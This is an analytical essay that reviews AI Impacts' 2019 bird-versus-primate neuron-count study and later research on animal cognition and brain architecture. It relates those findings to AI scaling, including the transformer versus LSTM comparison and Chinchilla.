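The macaw has 43 per cent more pallial neurons than the squirrel monkey, and the grey parrot has 92 per cent more than the owl monkey. The parrot and owl monkey, the small-brained pair, therefore differ by almost the factor of two that was supposed to separate large brains from small ones. The two monkeys differ by a factor of three.

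If pallial neurons are the ones that matter for intelligence, the parrots had an advantage in both pairs and still only tied. That would suggest that the primate architecture produces more intelligence per neuron. A fairer comparison would then have used larger monkeys with closer neuron counts, pairing the macaw with the rhesus macaque (1.71 billion cortical neurons) and the grey parrot with the crab-eating macaque (0.80 billion).

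If neurons in the cerebellum contribute just as much, the original pairs are fair. But the relative importance of different brain parts is still under debate, as Kverková, Marhounová and colleagues (2022) note in *The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes*. Some evidence suggests that the cerebellum matters. *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* cites growing evidence that connections between the cortex and the cerebellum are essential to complex thinking in primates. It also reports that a cluster of cells linking the forebrain to the cerebellum is much larger in parrots than in other birds. Mammals have no comparable cluster and use a different route, so parrots and primates seem to have strengthened the same connection independently.

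AI Impacts was aware of the problem and considered several possibilities. As mammal brains grew, the cerebellum may have taken over some of the work of a crowded cortex, or it may have acquired functions that birds lack. The extra cerebellar tissue may also be a poor use of space. AI Impacts also notes that neurons in the mammalian cerebrum use about ten times as much energy as those in the cerebellum. If the same is true of birds, which nobody had verified in 2019, the parrots' brains use more energy than the monkeys'. The study would then have matched the animals on neuron count but not on energy, although AI Impacts treats both as possible limits on intelligence.

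Pallial neurons may not predict ability very well either. In *Apes, feathered apes, and pigeons*, Güntürkün, Ströckens and colleagues (2017) point out that ravens and keas, a kind of parrot, perform about as well as chimpanzees in cognitive studies, though they have 1.2 to 1.3 billion pallial neurons and chimpanzees have 7.4 billion. Pigeons have one twenty-seventh as many as the blue-and-yellow macaw, yet they matched monkeys at remembering coloured squares, ordering groups of objects by number, and telling written English words from nonsense. They did worse at recognising themselves in mirrors, and their close relatives, ring doves, did worse at tracking hidden objects.

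Pigeons were also slower to learn these tasks, needed more examples to grasp an abstract rule, and had more trouble applying it to new material. Güntürkün and colleagues suggest that extra neurons may not be necessary for a given ability but may make learning faster and more flexible. If so, field reports are poor evidence of the effects of neuron count, because they mostly describe what an animal ends up doing and seldom how many attempts it took to learn. A parrot and a monkey could look equally clever in the wild and still differ in how fast they learn.

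### AI Impacts' own conclusions

AI Impacts found the survey method noisy, with little agreement about how important some categories were or how animals ranked within them. It concluded that its data weakly support the idea that birds and primates with similar neuron counts have similar abilities, and do not support the idea that one architecture is generally much better.

The first conclusion is safer. If either architecture were greatly superior, raters would probably have noticed it in both pairs, but they didn't. The second conclusion holds only if the ratings are accurate, the opposite differences in the two pairs cancel for a good reason, and the whole-brain neuron count is the right one to match.

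In the blog post, McCaslin described the result as mostly a demonstration that the "old self-flattering dogma of primate exceptionalism" is wrong. McCaslin also saw a trend of evolution achieving a lot by adding neurons instead of refining the design to get the most from a given number. The study supports the trend much less. Parrots only have to do about as well as monkeys to cast doubt on primate exceptionalism, and laboratory work on birds had already cast doubt on it. The claim about adding neurons requires the larger-brained animals to be more intelligent, and in this survey the evidence for that depends on tool use.

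AI Impacts adds two caveats about what any comparison of birds and primates could show. One is that the two groups differ mainly in the pallium and share the structures beneath it, which might do preparatory work that both kinds of pallium need to function so well. AI Impacts considers this less likely because octopuses are intelligent and have no brain structures in common with birds or mammals. Octopuses show that intelligent behaviour is possible without a vertebrate's lower brain, but not that a pallium would work as well on top of a different lower brain. An octopus also has only about 500 million neurons, a third as many as an owl monkey.

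Also, no bird in the data had more neurons than a small monkey, so even a real tie between birds and primates might not hold at the 28 billion neurons of a chimpanzee.

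## Later evidence on brains, neuron counts and AI scaling, 2019 to 2026

In the 2019 Slate Star Codex post *Neurons And Intelligence*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander drew much bolder conclusions from AI Impacts' study. Alexander suggested that the number of neurons in an animal's cortex comes surprisingly close to determining its intelligence, and that the differences between bird and mammal brain architecture don't matter much. AI researchers would then have no particular reason to copy the columns of the primate cortex. If they built systems that work as animal brains do, abilities might rise roughly in line with computing power, which Alexander estimated was growing tenfold every 5 to 12 years.

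AI Impacts had claimed only weak support for the idea that animals with similar neuron counts have similar abilities. Alexander was struck that raters placed the macaw above the owl monkey, which has half as many neurons, and called it a "pretty crushing blow to us monkeys". The macaw's lead comes from tool use. Averaged over navigation and social behaviour, the two were level despite the difference in neuron count.

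McCaslin matched the animals on neurons in the whole brain. Alexander preferred to count only those in the cortex, because elephants have more neurons than humans overall but only a third as many in the cortex (5 billion against 15 billion). By that count, the parrots had far more neurons than the monkeys they were paired with, so equal performance contradicts Alexander's claim that bird brains do as well as ours neuron for neuron.

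The survey also cannot support a forecast that ability will rise in proportion to computing power, because two brain sizes in each group are too few to distinguish a straight line from a curve that flattens out. If ability rises with the logarithm of neuron count, each tenfold increase in neurons adds the same amount to ability instead of multiplying it by ten.

Alexander named a counterexample to the rule about neuron numbers: pilot whales, which have about 37 billion cortical neurons, twice as many as humans. He wondered whether their nerve signals travel slowly or the count was wrong, then moved on with a joke. A review by Dicke and Roth, which the post quotes, attributes whales' limited abilities to a thin cortex, sparsely packed neurons and slow conduction along nerve fibres. That may be right, but it means that brain design matters as well as the number of neurons.

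### Birds and primates on the same tests

McCaslin had relied on field reports because researchers had rarely given birds and primates the same test. In *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, Pika, Sima and colleagues (2020) gave eight hand-raised ravens an adapted version of the Primate Cognition Test Battery, which psychologists had designed to compare children with apes. The physical tasks included tracking food under moving cups and choosing an intact string over a cut one. The social tasks included following a person's gaze and working out which cup someone was trying to open. The ravens answered by pointing or pecking with their beaks.

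The ravens did about as well as chimpanzees and orangutans at judging quantities and reading intentions. They did slightly worse on cause and effect and on communication, and clearly worse on the spatial tasks.

The ravens' scores add to the evidence that birds can do well on such tests without a layered cortex and with far fewer pallial neurons than apes have. Either ravens get much more out of each neuron, or the battery does not detect what the apes' extra neurons do. The second explanation is plausible, since long-tailed macaques and olive baboons also scored about as well as apes on the battery, although the apes' brains are roughly two to six times as large.

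Parrots did badly on the same tasks. Krasheninnikova, Berardi and colleagues (2019), in *Primate cognition test battery in parrots*, tested four species, including the grey parrot and two macaws closely related to the blue-and-yellow macaw. All four scored at about chance, and the macaws did no better than the grey parrots. The researchers could not tell whether the parrots lacked the abilities or the tasks did not suit them. The parrots scored significantly worse than primates on only one of the battery's scales, but this is weak evidence that their abilities are similar, because the parrots may have been guessing.

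Pika and colleagues suspect that upbringing explains part of the contrast between ravens and parrots. The two people who tested the ravens had also raised them. The parrots worked with ten people who knew them but had not raised them, and with four strangers.

Tests of self-control also give no clear ranking of the parrots. *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* (2017) reports that, in the transparent-tube task, two species from the blue-and-yellow macaw's genus succeeded on 51 and 59 per cent of trials, and grey parrots on 34 per cent. But Rössler and Auersperg (2022), in *Recent developments in parrot cognition*, describe a test of patience in which grey parrots waited up to 50 seconds for preferred food, longer than the macaws did.

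None of these experiments included squirrel monkeys or owl monkeys, so they can't show whether AI Impacts' raters put the four animals in the right order. Laboratory work on the two kinds of parrot has not confirmed the large lead that tool use gave the macaw.

### Does neuron count predict ability?

*Neuron numbers link innovativeness with both absolute and relative brain size* (Sol, Olkowicz and colleagues, 2022) provides the strongest later support for AI Impacts' assumption that more neurons bring more intelligence within a single architecture. Sol and colleagues combined neuron counts for 111 bird species with a database of more than 4,400 reports of wild birds eating new foods or finding food in new ways. They counted reports and adjusted for research effort, as Reader and colleagues had done with primates, and also adjusted for shared ancestry, geographic range and life in cities.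 They excluded owls, which are hard to watch at night, leaving 99 species to compare.

Birds with more neurons in the pallium innovated more, especially in technique. Neurons in the cerebellum also predicted innovation, though less well, and those in the brainstem predicted it least well. This favours matching animals on pallial neurons, as Alexander wanted, but it doesn't justify ignoring the cerebellum. Species with more densely packed neurons innovated less, so innovation in birds seems to depend on the number of neurons rather than their density.

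The result concerns birds only, and the evidence from primates is less favourable. Fichtel, Dinter and Kappeler (2020), in *The lemur baseline*, gave the primate battery to three species of lemur. A grey mouse lemur's brain takes up 1.6 cubic centimetres, a ruffed lemur's 32 and a chimpanzee's 368. Yet the lemur species did not differ from each other in average performance. They did worse than monkeys and apes on physical tasks but matched them on social ones. However, no lemur solved the social learning task and only one solved the tool-use task. Fichtel and colleagues left both tasks out of their comparisons between species, which makes small brains look better than they are.

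A dispute about dinosaurs led to a broader criticism of neuron counts. In 2023, Herculano-Houzel estimated from the size of fossil braincases that *Tyrannosaurus rex* had 2 to 3 billion forebrain neurons, and proposed that it was as intelligent as a baboon or macaque. In *How smart was T. rex?*, Caspar, Gutiérrez-Ibáñez and colleagues (2024) put the figure at 245 to 360 million if its neurons were as sparse as those of living reptiles, and at 1 to 2 billion if they were as dense as a bird's. They added that even an accurate count would reveal little about intelligence. Giraffes have 1.7 billion forebrain neurons, more than the 1.1 billion of capuchin monkeys, which are skilled tool users. Orcas have 43 billion cortical neurons, even more than pilot whales. They also say that other researchers have repeatedly failed to replicate the link between brain size and test performance in primates,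 including the link in Deaner's data, which AI Impacts had used to defend its field-report method.

Caspar and colleagues note that, under a strict definition, only 9 genera of birds and 20 of primates use tools. Among crows, only the New Caledonian crow and the Hawaiian crow are known to make and use tools in the wild. Both live on remote islands and have unusually straight beaks. Caspar and colleagues argue that tool use appears where an animal's surroundings make it useful, and that neuron counts are too crude to distinguish tool users from their relatives. If they are right, the tool-use scores that put the macaw and the squirrel monkey ahead in the 2019 survey may reflect how those animals get their food more than the size of their brains.

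The bird study and the critics' examples are compatible, because neuron count can raise innovation on average across 99 species and still be a poor guide to any one of them. Exceptions matter far more in a comparison of four animals, where a single one, such as the giraffe, would break the pattern. In *T. rex cognition was T. rex-like*, Jensen, Jacobs and colleagues (2025) criticize the dinosaur dispute for largely overlooking what cognition is for, and partly overlooking how hard it is to estimate neuron numbers.

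### How different the two designs are

In 2020, Stacho and colleagues confirmed that the bird pallium is more like a mammal's than it looks. They traced local connections and, as *Conscious birds* explains, used polarised light to map the direction of individual nerve fibres. The fibres cross in layers and columns, and the same small circuit repeats across the tissue, much as in mammalian cortex.

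This arrangement occurs only in the sensory areas of the bird pallium. *Visual categories and concepts in the avian brain* reports that the nidopallium caudolaterale has no columns. This region does the job of the mammalian prefrontal cortex, which is heavily involved in planning and self-control. Like the prefrontal cortex, it is a hub connected to sensory, emotional and movement areas. The "structureless blob" in McCaslin's blog post is therefore a poor description of the areas where birds process sights and sounds, but a better one of the area that matters most for reasoning.

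Two papers in *Science* in February 2025 suggest that the repeated circuits evolved separately in birds and mammals. If both groups had inherited them from their common ancestor, the circuits would have had to evolve only once. *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes* compared when neurons form and which genes they use in chicks, geckos and mammals. Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, catalogued the cell types of the chicken pallium and compared them with those of other animals. According to AlphaGalileo's summary of the second paper, *Birds Have Developed Complex Brains Independently from Mammals*, birds kept most of the inhibitory neurons that all vertebrates share, but their excitatory neurons, which carry information through the pallium, evolved in their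 own way. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) calls the two papers the best evidence yet that the circuits behind intelligence arose separately in birds and mammals, though it describes the circuits as surprisingly similar.

Separate origins strengthen the argument from convergent evolution, because evolution, a blind search, evidently found a workable circuit more than once. But the similarity between the two lineages' circuits weakens the claim that many architectures would work, since good designs may be few even if evolution can reach them. The similarity may extend beyond the senses. Gogola, Joyce and colleagues (2025), in *NSF Workshop Report*, describe convergence between crows and primates in the circuits and molecules behind working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it.

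Kverková and colleagues assembled neuron counts for 251 species of birds, mammals and reptiles, and found that birds and mammals had increased their neuron numbers independently. Rössler and Auersperg, summarising the work, describe four major shifts. Early birds and early mammals each evolved more densely packed neurons, and large changes followed in the group of land birds that includes parrots and crows, and in monkeys and apes. This fits McCaslin's idea that evolution achieved a lot by adding neurons. But four major shifts in some 300 million years is not many, and each changed how brains are built, so adding neurons may itself have required design improvements.

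Architecture may also limit how many neurons a brain can use effectively. A layered sheet can fold as it grows, which brings neighbouring areas closer together and shortens the fibres between them. Caspar and colleagues point out that a forebrain made of clusters cannot fold this way. This is one reason why layered and clustered brains that perform equally well when small might not do so when larger.

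AI Impacts had worried that the parrots' brains might use more energy than the monkeys'. In a 2022 study cited by Rössler and Auersperg, von Eugen and colleagues found that a pigeon neuron uses about a third as much glucose per minute as a mammalian one, which suggests the opposite. This may not hold for parrots, but if it does, they run as many neurons as a monkey on much less energy. If the two perform equally well with equal neuron counts, parrots would then get more performance from the same amount of energy, because of the design of their cells.

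### From brains to AI systems

Alexander later returned to the subject in Astral Codex Ten's *Why Should Intelligence Be Related To Neuron Count?*, this time citing AI as evidence. AI systems with more parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, tend to do better on benchmarks. Alexander was puzzled about why size should help. Extra neurons might store more patterns, but someone who has practised thousands of puzzles will still lose to a genius who has seen only a few.

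Alexander's preferred answer is that any brain or network has more concepts to represent than neurons, so each neuron has to represent several concepts, which reduces precision. With more neurons, each one has fewer concepts to represent. A friend quoted in the post adds that a system with more components than it needs has many ways of representing the right answer, so it finds one sooner. This is speculation, but it agrees with Güntürkün and colleagues' suggestion that extra neurons mainly make animals learn faster.

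The friend also thinks neural networks are nothing special, because other methods, such as genetic algorithms, can represent an equally rich set of functions if they are large enough. But design could still matter as well as scale, because two systems that can represent the same function may need very different sizes and amounts of training to learn it.

With AI, unlike with parrots, researchers can change one factor and hold the others constant. In 2020, OpenAI researchers compared two language model designs across a range of sizes. One was the older LSTM, and the other was the transformer, on which most current systems build. Both improved as they grew, but the transformer's lead widened, so the design affected how much size helped. Comparing only small models would have understated the difference, and comparing brains only up to 3 billion neurons could do the same.

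A parameter in an AI model usually sets the strength of one connection, so it is closer to a synapse, the junction between two neurons, than to a neuron. If every neuron in one layer of a network connects to every neuron in the next, doubling the number of neurons in both layers quadruples the parameters between them. McCaslin's twofold difference in neurons therefore doesn't correspond to any fixed difference in the size of an AI model.

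The computing power needed to train a language model rises roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of text. In 2022, DeepMind used about as much computing power to train a model called Chinchilla as it had used for an earlier one, Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters and learned from more than four times as much text. It did better on most tests, contrary to what one would predict from parameter counts alone.

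McCaslin's study matched animals on neuron count but not on experience, the counterpart of training data in AI. The two may be correlated in nature. Sol and colleagues found that birds with more pallial neurons also spend longer developing after they hatch, which gives them more time to learn before they must fend for themselves. A large-brained bird's abilities might therefore come from its neurons, its long development or both.

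The ravens in Pika and colleagues' experiment, however, did about as well at four months old as at 16 months, so much of their ability must come from inheritance or very early learning. A language model normally begins training with random parameters, so its designers or its data have to supply whatever a raven inherits through evolution.
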